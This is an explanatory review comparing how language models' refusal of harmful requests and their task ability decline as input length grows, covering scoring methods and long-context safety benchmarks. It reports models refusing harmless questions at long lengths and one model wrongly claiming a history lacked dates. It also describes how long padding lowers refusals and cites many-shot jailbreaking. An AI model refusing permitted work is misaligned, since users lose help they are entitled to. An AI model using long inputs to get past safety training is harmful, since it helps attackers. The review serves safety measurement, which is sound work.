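# Does Language Model Safety Decline Faster Than Capability as Context Grows?

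## What is being compared, and what would "faster" mean?

Large language models are programs that read text and write text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and so do agents, which carry out longer jobs by calling tools such as web search or a code editor and reading the results. The companies that build these models train them to do useful work and to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm. Both behaviours can weaken as the input grows. Performance on harmless tasks tends to fall, which researchers call context rot, and models sometimes comply in a long input with a harmful request they would have refused in a short one.

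If safety declines faster than capability as context grows, there is a range of context lengths at which a model no longer refuses harmful requests but can still carry them out. If the two decline together, the model becomes less guarded but also less useful to anyone with bad intentions. Few studies have measured both declines on the same models at the same lengths, and even in those studies, which one declines faster can depend on the unit of measurement.

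### Tokens and context windows

A token is the unit of text that a model reads. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives its length as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. The same passage can contain a different number of tokens in another model, and the ratios differ between languages.

Context length is the number of tokens in a model's input when it responds, including the latest question, any documents, the earlier conversation and any tool outputs. The context window is the largest context length the model accepts. A model with a million-token window may have a context length of only a few dozen tokens when it answers a one-line question.

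Context windows grew very quickly and then stopped growing. ChatGPT could process 8,192 tokens when it came out in November 2022, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025). A year later OpenAI offered 128,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic offered 200,000 with Claude 2.1. Google reached one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and later two million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, in data that ran to June 2025. By the end of 2025 Understanding AI expected leading models to stay near one million tokens through 2026, because longer windows cost more to run and strain the underlying architecture. That forecast looks right so far. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be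 input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one million, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists up to one million.

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in, but the window's size is a poor guide to how well the model uses that text. In the Epoch AI data, GPT-4.1 had a window of one million tokens but maintained 80% accuracy on two long-context benchmarks only up to about 2,400 tokens.

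### Safety training and refusal

A newly trained language model will continue almost any text, including a harmful one. Developers then use safety training to change this behavior. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a common two-step method used for OpenAI's models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that pair a prompt with a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

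For years, models were graded on whether they complied in full with acceptable requests and refused all others. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes safety depend too heavily on how a request looks. They gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting a material found in fireworks, both asking for the same facts. The model answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

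Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, grades the answer. The scoring system gives each response a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed answer that clearly breaks the safety policy has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it is. A curt refusal may have *s* = 1 but earns little, because *h* is low. The model earns more by explaining why it will not give the dangerous details and offering what it safely can, or by answering in general terms where the policy allows. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also moves from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

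This change complicates comparisons across years. When a 2024 model stopped refusing, it had usually started complying, but a 2026 model may stop refusing and still say nothing harmful. Refusal counts alone are therefore not enough to tell whether safety declines less in newer models.

### Why most safety tests are short

Most requests in the standard collections of harmful requests are only a sentence or two long. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two of the best-known collections, largely test whether models refuse requests that state their aim openly. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize earlier safety evaluations in *When Refusals Fail* for using short prompts and a fixed check for refusal.

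One reason is that in mid-2023 several widely used models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, had windows of about 4,000 tokens, so they could not be tested on long inputs. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also found plenty of safety training data for short prompts and almost none for long ones. Models they trained on a mixture of short safety examples and ordinary long documents improved less on long-context safety than those trained on long safety examples, so good behaviour on short prompts is weak evidence of good behaviour on long ones.

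The other part is the cost of testing. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and double that when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Submitting a hundred harmful requests of 40 tokens each costs about four cents. Submitting each one inside 900,000 tokens of other text brings the total to $1,800 for one model at one length, before output charges and any discounts for reused text. Running as many harmless tasks for comparison doubles the cost, so researchers may be tempted to save money by running fewer of them. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks beyond 10,000 tokens of added text, partly because its early results were stable and partly because of the expense.

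### What the rates count

In a hypothetical test, a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 40 and fulfils 36. The other 24 responses do neither. Some are garbled, some get the task wrong, and some are harmless general remarks.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines for any reason, which is 40% in the invented case. The non-refusal rate is the remaining 60%, including failed and useless answers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, here 36%. A response counts as a success only if the model does not refuse and is able to do the task. An attack here is any attempt to get harmful help from the model, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get past its refusals. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both the non-refusal rate and the attack success rate. The difference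 between them, 24 points in the invented case, is the share of requests that the model did not refuse but answered with nothing useful to an attacker.

The safety rate is the share of responses to risky inputs that a judge, usually another language model, does not count as harmful. If the judge counts only the 36 fulfilled requests as harmful, the safety rate is 64%, compared with a refusal rate of 40%. If a stricter judge also counts ten of the half-finished answers as harmful, the safety rate drops to 54% without any change in the model.

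Each study sets its own threshold for an unsafe response. Fu and colleagues have a judge score every response from 1 to 5 and treat only a 5, full delivery of the harmful aim, as unsafe. This is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it also counts a response as safe if it scores 4 or if the model lost track of the request. The safety rate is then one minus the attack success rate, so it rises when a model becomes less able to carry out harmful requests. To tell whether refusal has weakened, researchers have to look at refusals separately.

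Refusals are also hard to measure. Shah and colleagues identify them by matching the opening words of a response against a list of stock phrases, while Hadeliya and colleagues use a language model. Phrase matching takes little computation and is repeatable, but it can miss a refusal that is worded unusually, and it can count a response as a refusal when it begins with an apology and then supplies what the user asked for.

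Capability means the ability to do a harmless task correctly. Studies measure it as accuracy on questions with known answers, or as a completion score when the task has several steps. The definition excludes harmful tasks because a model's score on them depends on its willingness as well as its ability.

### Attack success as a product

The two hurdles give a simple decomposition:

attack success rate = non-refusal rate × success rate among the requests the model does not refuse

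This is exact as long as no response counts as both a refusal and a success. In the invented example, 60% × 60% = 36%. The next example, also invented, compares a short input with two possible outcomes at a longer one.

| | Non-refusal rate | Success among requests not refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short input | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Long input, ability weakens | 60% | 60% | 36% |
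| Long input, ability collapses | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Refusals fall from 80% to 40% in both long-input rows, but successful attacks double in one and become slightly rarer in the other. The two models would look equally damaged in a study that reported only refusals. If the study reported only attack success, one model would look far more dangerous than before and the other slightly safer, even though the second model's refusal rate had also halved.

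Attack success is the non-refusal rate multiplied by the success rate on requests the model doesn't refuse. The non-refusal rate tripled to 60%, so attack success rises as long as the second rate stays above 30%, a third of its starting value. At exactly 30%, attack success is still 18% (60% × 30%). Above that, longer input helps the attacker even though the model has become less capable.

The bottom row offers only temporary reassurance. The model refuses too rarely, and harm is prevented only because it performs poorly at that length. If the next version handles long inputs as well as short ones and refuses no more often, attack success would rise to 60% × 90%, or 54%. Better long-context performance, which developers are working hard to achieve, would by itself more than triple attack success.

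The second factor, the success rate among requests the model does not refuse, is also an unreliable measure of ability, because the set of requests it covers changes as refusals change. Suppose there are 100 harmful requests, of which 20 are mild and easy and 80 are flagrant and hard. At any input length, the model completes 90% of the easy ones it attempts and 50% of the hard ones. On a short input it attempts all the easy requests and refuses all the hard ones, so its success rate is 90%. On a long input it also attempts 40 of the hard ones. It then completes 18 easy requests and 20 hard ones out of 60 attempted, so its success rate falls to 63% even though its ability has not changed.

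So researchers cannot tell from harmful requests alone whether a model has lost ability. They also need a matched benign control, which is a harmless task with the same structure and length as the harmful one. If the model still does the harmless task well at 100,000 tokens, then length has not destroyed the skills that the two tasks share. If its performance on the harmless task collapses, a fall in attack success is weak evidence about safety.

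### How the scale can reverse the answer

Even with a perfect control, "faster" must be defined in a particular unit. In another invented case, a model's capability falls from 95% to 75% and its safety rate falls from 99% to 90% over the same increase in context length.

| Scale | Capability, 95% to 75% | Safety, 99% to 90% | Larger decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 20 | 9 | Capability |
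| Share of the starting score lost | 21% | 9% | Capability |
| Growth in failures | 5 times | 10 times | Safety |
| Log-odds lost | 1.8 | 2.4 | Safety |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A success rate of 95% is odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

For capability, the odds fall from 19 to 3, and the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.10, a drop of about 1.8. For safety, the odds fall from 99 to 9, and the log-odds from 4.60 to 2.20, a drop of about 2.4.

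Log-odds stretch out the ends of the percentage scale, where a small change in points can be a large change in reliability. A fall from 99% to 90% is a loss of 2.4 in log-odds, and the same loss would take a model from 50% to about 8%. When the attack success rate is the complement of the safety rate, the two change by the same amount in log-odds, with opposite signs. Ratios lack this symmetry, because the same fall from 99% to 90% is both a 9% drop in safe responses and a tenfold rise in harmful ones.

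The two scales that show safety declining faster in the table can disagree in other cases. If capability falls from 60% to 40% and safety from 99% to 98%, safety failures double while capability failures grow by half, so safety declines faster by that measure. In log-odds, capability declines faster, losing 0.8 while safety loses 0.7.

Which scale to use depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether to let a model summarise long contracts will care about percentage points, because its customers will notice 20 more failed tasks in every hundred. The team that reviews harmful outputs will care about the multiple, because a million risky requests would now produce 100,000 harmful responses instead of 10,000. Log-odds are probably the fairest single scale for the more theoretical question of whether length disturbs safety more than capability, since the two nearly always start from different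 scores. But using log-odds assumes that a given disturbance moves them by a similar amount whatever the starting score.

The safety gap is how much more safety declines than capability over the same increase in context length. In the invented case, the gap is 9 − 20 = −11 percentage points, so capability declined more on that scale. In log-odds, it is about +0.6, so safety declined more. Because the choice of scale can change the sign, a gap means little unless its scale is stated.

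"Faster" can also mean "sooner". Safety might decline between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens and then hold steady, while capability holds steady until 100,000 tokens and then declines. Safety would have declined more at 50,000 tokens, but capability could have declined more by 200,000. A study that tests two context lengths can show which declined more between them, but it needs several lengths to show which declined first.

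### Scores, refusals and added text that mislead

Scores close to 0% or 100% hide changes in the true rate. A model that passes all 100 requests in a safety test could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, because at that rate it would pass all 100 roughly one time in twenty. Its failure rate could therefore rise from 0.1% to 3% and it might still pass every request. The problem is obvious in log-odds, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite and researchers have to adjust the counts before they can compute anything.

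Scores on harmless tasks have the same weakness. Fu and colleagues ran a matched benign control at equal lengths, which few others have done, and one of their models scored between 95% and 100% on nearly all of it. This is good evidence that the model could still do the task, but weaker evidence that its ability had not declined at all, because a task this easy could hide a decline. At the other end of the scale, GPT-5 refused so many harmful tasks in tests by Hadeliya and colleagues that its completion score on them started very low, and they did not draw strong conclusions from the small drop that followed.

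A model may also refuse because a long input has made it lose track of the task, not because it judged the request harmful, and a count of refusals will still record this as a success for safety. Hadeliya and colleagues found that refusals by the small model GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to about 40% as they added 200,000 tokens of random text, while its score on harmless tasks halved. They suspected that something other than safety training had caused the new refusals. Conversely, a model may overlook a harmful request in the middle of a long document and discuss the document instead. This counts as a non-refusal, so it can be mistaken for a decline in safety.

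Researchers can count refusals on the harmless control, where nothing calls for a refusal, so any increase must have another cause. They can also design the test so that a misunderstanding looks different from a bad decision. Huang and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, which typically have separate options for failing to understand the task, missing the relevant information, noticing the risk but responding unsafely anyway, and responding safely. This format is less realistic, since choosing a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one.

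Researchers usually lengthen a prompt with padding, which is text that leaves the task unchanged, but its subject and style can have effects of their own. An encyclopedia article on the same topic as the request may make the request look more suspicious or more scholarly. Random tokens resemble almost nothing in the model's training data. Hadeliya and colleagues compared random tokens, unrelated fiction, related Wikipedia articles and descriptions of other tasks. At the same lengths, GPT-4.1-nano did best with the fiction and worst with the other task descriptions. Both models they checked for the effect of position did better when the padding came before the task than when it came after.

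Comparing a bare request with the same request inside a themed document changes at least both the length and the subject matter of the context, so it does not show that length caused the whole difference. A cleaner design varies only the amount of padding and keeps its type and position fixed. A second run can then compare different kinds of text at a single length to show how much the subject matter contributes.

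### A test for each study

Many studies in this field aim to show that a weakness exists, and a safety curve alone is enough for that. The claim that safety declines faster than capability is stronger, and whether a study can support it depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Did the researchers measure safety and capability on the same models? A safety result for one model and a capability result for its larger sibling do not make a comparison, because models differ widely in how they respond to length.

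2. Did they measure both at the same context lengths, with the same kind of padding in the same position? A token count carries over only roughly between models, so the comparison within each model is the one to trust.

3. Is there a matched benign control, with scores that leave room to fall? General benchmarks of long-context ability are a poor substitute, because finding a fact in a document may be much easier or harder than the task in the harmful request. Without a control, a study can show that safety declines with length, but not that it outpaces ability.

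4. On what scale did safety lose more? If a study gives the starting and final rates, a reader can work out points, multiples and log-odds in a minute. When all three point the same way, the choice of scale stops mattering. When they disagree, "faster" is true only on the scale that the researchers name.

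## How much does task performance fall as the input grows?

The drop in performance ranges from almost nothing to most of the score, depending on the task. Leading models in 2026 can nearly always find a plainly stated fact in half a million tokens of text. At the same length, they often do no better than simple guessing rules at tracking a long series of small changes.

For years the standard test of how well models handle long inputs was the needle in a haystack. A researcher hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated document (the haystack) and asks the model a question about that sentence. The question usually shares words with the needle, so the model can succeed by matching them. Near-perfect scores encouraged the belief that handling long inputs was largely a solved problem.

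### The same task with more text around it

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) challenged that belief. Chroma has a commercial interest in the result because it makes a database that picks out relevant passages so that developers can send a model less text. But it published its code, and the design is careful. Its researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks whose difficulty stayed the same while the irrelevant text around them grew. The needle experiments covered eight input lengths and 11 needle positions in 194,480 model calls.

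One experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question and scored each pair by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the numerical representations of two texts align, with a maximum of 1. The scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.83. On short inputs, the stronger models answered well even when the similarity was low. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar pairs. The pairs were the same at every input length, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. The needle's position made no notable difference.

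The researchers also added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong, such as a professor's advice when the question was about a classmate's. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these drops grew as the input got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

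All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when they left the essays intact. This result was unexpected, and Chroma has no explanation for it. It is further evidence that performance depends on the kind of padding as well as its length.

In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about past chats, given either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version, including models that reasoned at length before answering. With the full history, the models also had to find the relevant parts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length as the needle experiments do. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history gave no dates for two events when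 it did.

### Losing accuracy without losing the information

A model can fail on a long input because it cannot find the relevant text, or because it finds the text and uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short arithmetic, general-knowledge and coding problems and put padding between the facts and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Across the paper's experiments, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%.

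They then removed possible causes one at a time. Replacing the padding essays with blank spaces helped, but Llama's score still fell by 48% at 30,000 tokens on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list. When they moved the facts next to the question, scores still fell by up to 20%. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the padding, so the only remaining change was the greater distance between the facts and the question. Llama's score on the addition task still fell from 97% to 47%.

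The larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any of the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4, and its score on school mathematics rose by 6. But Claude's general-knowledge score fell from 82% to about 15%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so Claude probably often failed to choose one. The Claude figures may contain a copying error, because the reported results on two unrelated tasks are identical.

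Du and colleagues recovered much of the loss by having Mistral 7B, another small open model, recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from that recitation in a fresh prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of padding, its score on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. A low score on a long input therefore does not prove that a model cannot do the task at that length.

Padding does not cause a large loss in performance in every small model. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) repeated this kind of padding test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and the share of arithmetic failures stayed within four points up to 63,000 tokens. This result covers only one model and one family of tasks.

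### Different abilities decline at different rates

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens, doubling the length at each step. It measured seven abilities: retrieval, combining scattered information, reasoning over a network of links, answering questions from documents, in-context learning, understanding code, and remembering conversations.

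Their scores are averages over a range of lengths. If *s*ᵢ is a model's score at length *ℓ*ᵢ, the average from *ℓ*₀ to *ℓ*ₙ is:

average = Σ (*ℓ*ᵢ₊₁ − *ℓ*ᵢ) × (*s*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (*ℓ*ₙ − *ℓ*₀)

A score labelled "1M" is an average over input lengths up to one million tokens, not the score at one million tokens. It is the area under the curve of score against length, divided by the width of the range. Each length tested is double the one before, so the stretch from 512,000 to one million tokens has about half the weight in this average.

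Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average retrieval score was 85 over the range up to 128,000 tokens and 50 over the range up to one million. These averages understate the drop because the longer range includes the shorter one. Between 128,000 and one million tokens, the average was about 45. In-context learning still averaged 98 over the longer range, a drop of at most about two points from the shorter range, since scores cannot exceed 100.

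Other models declined just as unevenly across tasks. GPT-5.2 averaged 98 on in-context learning over the longer range, but its score for answering questions from documents fell from 75 to 31. GLM-5, a Chinese open model, lost 81% of its question-answering score but none of its in-context learning score. Code understanding declined relatively little in most models.

Some of these drops have little to do with context rot, because the researchers cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, so part of the 12-point fall in its overall score between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens must come from text the model never received. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens, so truncation can explain little of its decline.

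So there is no single capability curve to compare with safety. If Gemini's safety rate had fallen from 95% to 85% over the same range, it would have declined faster in percentage points than in-context learning but much more slowly than retrieval. A researcher could truthfully report that safety declined faster or slower than capability, depending on the benchmark chosen.

The relevant ability is the one the harmful task requires. A harmful request stated in one sentence at the end of a long input needs no retrieval, while a task whose details are scattered across many documents needs a lot of it. Many-shot jailbreaking depends on in-context learning, which held up best in Gemini. A model's score on one ability also poorly predicts its score on another. Across the 26 models in ATLAS, the rank correlation between code understanding and retrieval at 128,000 tokens was 0.07, where 0 means no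 relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The near-perfect scores on Fu and colleagues' harmless control are therefore evidence only about the kind of task that the control matched.

### When models stop answering harmless questions

Long inputs can also make models decline harmless questions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated a reference work about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so models had to rely on the supplied text. Some questions asked for a fact directly. Others stated a false value, such as the wrong width for a star, and asked whether it was right. The text gave the correct value, so a good answer would have corrected the mistake. The table shows the share of these false-premise questions that each model declined.

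| Model | 2K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

The rise is uneven, and its size varies greatly between models. The questions differed between lengths, but Eliav also repeated the same 20 questions at every length and still found the rise.

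At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku declined to check a claim about a fact in the text 70% of the time. Yet when Eliav asked for such facts directly at that length, every model answered at least 98% correctly. The models rarely accepted the false value in a claim, and they never invented answers to questions the text didn't answer. Eliav suggests that training against confident mistakes may have made models more likely to decline when unsure, but did not test this.

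These responses cited insufficient information, not an objection to the request. They would still count towards a refusal rate, so a model that has merely stopped answering could look safe.

A harmless control allows a rough correction. Let *s* be the chance that a model declines a harmful request on safety grounds, and *b* the chance that it declines for some unrelated reason. If the two are independent, the observed refusal rate *R* is:

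*R* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)

Rearranging gives *s* = 1 − (1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*). For example, a hypothetical model refuses 90% of harmful requests and no harmless ones on short inputs, but 92% of harmful requests and 70% of harmless ones on long inputs. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rises by two points, while the estimate of *s* falls from 90% to 73%.

The correction becomes unreliable when a model declines nearly everything. If *b* is 90%, a refusal rate of 95% implies an *s* of 50%, while a rate of 97% implies 70%, and a small sampling error could produce that difference. Using Haiku's 90% as *b* for an ordinary harmful request would also be wrong, because that figure comes from false-premise questions that required the model to look something up.

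The wording of a refusal can be misleading. In another of Chroma's experiments, models had to copy a text made of one repeated word with a single different word in it. GPT-4.1 declined 2.55% of the time, typically starting at about 2,500 words, with responses such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the time and sometimes cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted material. A phrase-matching check would count GPT-4.1's response as a safety refusal, although the task was harmless.

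Refusals also distort the capability side of the comparison, because declining a harmless question lowers the score. A model that refuses more often on long inputs will therefore seem to lose capability faster than safety, even if it has become no better at recognising harm. Chroma excluded failures to attempt the copying task from its accuracy scores and reported them separately, which makes it easier to distinguish refusals from a loss of capability.

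### How much the decline has shrunk since 2024

Models have improved greatly at simple retrieval since 2024. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) ran older and newer open models on the same tests. The table compares Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026 that is less than half as large.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B, 8K to 128K tokens | Gemma 4 31B, 8K to 128K tokens |
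|---|---|---|
| Finding stated facts | 99.9 to 37.8 | 100.0 to 99.1 |
| Picking out one of several similar requests in a conversation | 57.2 to 12.0 | 91.1 to 62.8 |
| Following links in a network | 24.2 to 7.5 | 75.1 to 42.7 |

The loss on finding facts shrank from 62 points to one. On the network test, Gemma lost more points than Llama (32 versus 17) because it started much higher. Gemma lost 43% of its starting score and Llama lost 69%. This comparison is rough because Llama's results were erratic, rising to 47.9 at 16,000 tokens before they fell. Gemma scored far higher than Llama at every length, but its decline was still large.

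The leading commercial models have improved over much longer ranges. The next table uses the ATLAS averages for retrieval, combining information and reasoning together.

| Model | Average, 8K–128K tokens | Average, 8K–1M tokens | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 65.4 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 12 |

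Larger context windows explain some of this, especially for Claude Opus 4.5, which received truncated inputs. They are less likely to explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.4 already had a one-million-token window.

Older tests are now too easy to measure the remaining decline. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a standard long-context benchmark from 2024, as largely saturated, meaning that most leading models score near the top. Yen and colleagues therefore built tasks where the answer does not appear in the input. In state tracking, a model has to work out a final position after many changes, such as which cup hides a ball after a long series of swaps. In pattern learning, it has to predict something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from that player's past games.

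They tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reported standardised scores, which show how many standard deviations a result is above the average for all models and lengths. At 8,000 tokens, all three scored between 2.0 and 2.1 on state tracking. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen to 1.3, Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.5. Scores on pattern learning fell less for all three, although more examples should have made the task easier. At 512,000 tokens, leading models had nearly perfect retrieval but often did no better than crude guessing rules on the cup task and two similar ones.

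These results probably understate what the models can do in practice. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking, although a short program would solve some of those tasks exactly, and ran the commercial models at medium reasoning effort. Refusals did not lower the scores, because the researchers discarded the few samples, under 4%, that a commercial model refused. LEAPS did not include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, whose performance may decline less.

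In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used information at the start or end of an input better than information in between. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Developers can also avoid long contexts. In *You don't need long context* (2026), agents compacted their working context whenever it approached a set limit. On one set of long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat its normal score at every limit tested, by up to 4.4 points. Claude Opus 4.5 improved at every limit except the tightest, 16,000 tokens, where it lost 1.2 points. The method of shortening seems to matter, since *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that compressing the context made agents' success fall faster. That paper attributes the agents' decline mainly to the number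 of dependent steps. An agent that works well with compaction may keep most of its ability on a job of hundreds of thousands of tokens, because it never processes them all at once.

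## What do the long-context safety benchmarks show?

Models respond less safely to a harmful instruction when it comes with a long document than when it comes alone. In one test of 16 models, safety rates fell by 12 to 61 percentage points. The scoring rule and the subject of the documents each explain part of that fall. The researchers did not measure capability on the same inputs, and newer benchmarks have only begun to do so.

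### Safety with and without the document

The test comes from *LongSafety* by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), not the paper of the same name by Huang and colleagues. Crowd workers searched the web with keywords such as "fraud" and "gender bias" and collected documents of more than 3,000 words. For each document, they wrote three instructions that might lead a model to respond unsafely, and the researchers kept the one most likely to do so. The resulting 1,543 cases average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens.

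The cases cover seven safety issues: toxic content, biased opinions, physical and mental harm, illegal activities, unethical activities, privacy and property, and sensitive topics such as politics. The tasks are of six kinds: answering questions, writing new text, brainstorming, summarising, rewriting and role-playing. Some instructions ask for help with serious crimes, but others are much milder, such as "Rewrite the article to claim that all wars are just". A low safety rate on this benchmark therefore does not mean that a model would readily help a criminal.

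An automated judge running on GPT-4o mini labelled each response safe or unsafe. One part listed the risks in the instruction, another summarised the document, and a third used the list and summary to choose the label. The judge matched human labels on 92% of 500 test responses, while the human labellers had initially agreed with each other about 82% of the time. If its errors were random, they would pull every score towards 50% and make the falls look smaller than they were.

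All 16 models had lower safety scores with the document than without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell the least, from 89.9% to 77.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell the most, from 74.2% to 13.4%. Only the two Claude models stayed above 55%. Safety on short prompts was a poor predictor of safety on long ones. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had the second-highest short-prompt score of the eight open models but the second-lowest long-prompt score.

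### How the scoring rule widens the fall

Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. They judged each short case on a single response.

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of responding safely every time, and its two responses to a long case are independent. Its short score is *p* and its long score is *p*². A model that responds safely 80% of the time would score 80% on short cases and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% on long ones, so it would appear to lose 16 points although its behaviour had not changed. The apparent loss is largest, at 25 points, for a model that is safe half the time.

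Under the same assumption, the square root of the long score gives the chance that a single long response is safe. The last column of the table uses that figure.

| Model | Short score | Long score | Reported fall | Fall per response, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 12 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 25 | 5 |
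| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 33 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 61 | 38 |

Two responses to the same instruction probably agree more often than independent ones would. If so, and if the model is about equally safe in both positions, the true fall lies somewhere between the last two columns. If one position is much safer, the average fall could be smaller still. Some cases described by Lu and colleagues suggest such a difference, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B complying when the instruction came first and responding safely when it came last. Separate scores for the two positions would resolve this uncertainty.

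So the scoring rule could explain all of Mixtral's drop and most of Gemini's, but it cannot plausibly explain the collapse of the small Qwen and Llama models.

Some of the short cases also can't be completed without the missing document. A model told to rewrite "the article" but given no article may ask for the text, and the judge will presumably rate that response safe. The short score would then be high partly because the model could not do the task, and adding the document would make the task possible as well as test whether the model refuses. Question answering should be affected least, because most questions make sense on their own. With the document, the models averaged 46% on questions and below 30% on writing, brainstorming, summarising and rewriting.

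### Length or subject matter?

Adding a document changes the subject of the input as well as its length, so Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models. They took 400 cases and tested each instruction alone, with random words, with a document on a different safety issue, and with its own document. The random words and the two documents were equally long.

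All four models were least safe with the relevant document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects to each other. The two Llama models' safety varied little across the three kinds of text, so most of their drop in safety came from adding long text of any kind. Relevance mattered much more for the GPT-4o models.

A second experiment varied the length of the documents. The researchers took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words, cut them into 100-word paragraphs and had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each paragraph was to the safety keyword. They then built shorter versions from the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then stayed almost flat.

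The most relevant paragraphs went in first, so each extension made the text less relevant on average. GPT-4o's line may be flat because extra length made the model less safe while weaker relevance made it safer. The Llama result is stronger evidence that length reduces safety, because Llama's safety kept falling even as the added text became less relevant.

A model given relevant text seems to do more than copy answers from it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o mini refused an instruction presented alone but, when also given a document on the subject, listed attack methods that were not in the document. Lu and colleagues suggest that the document activates related knowledge the model already has.

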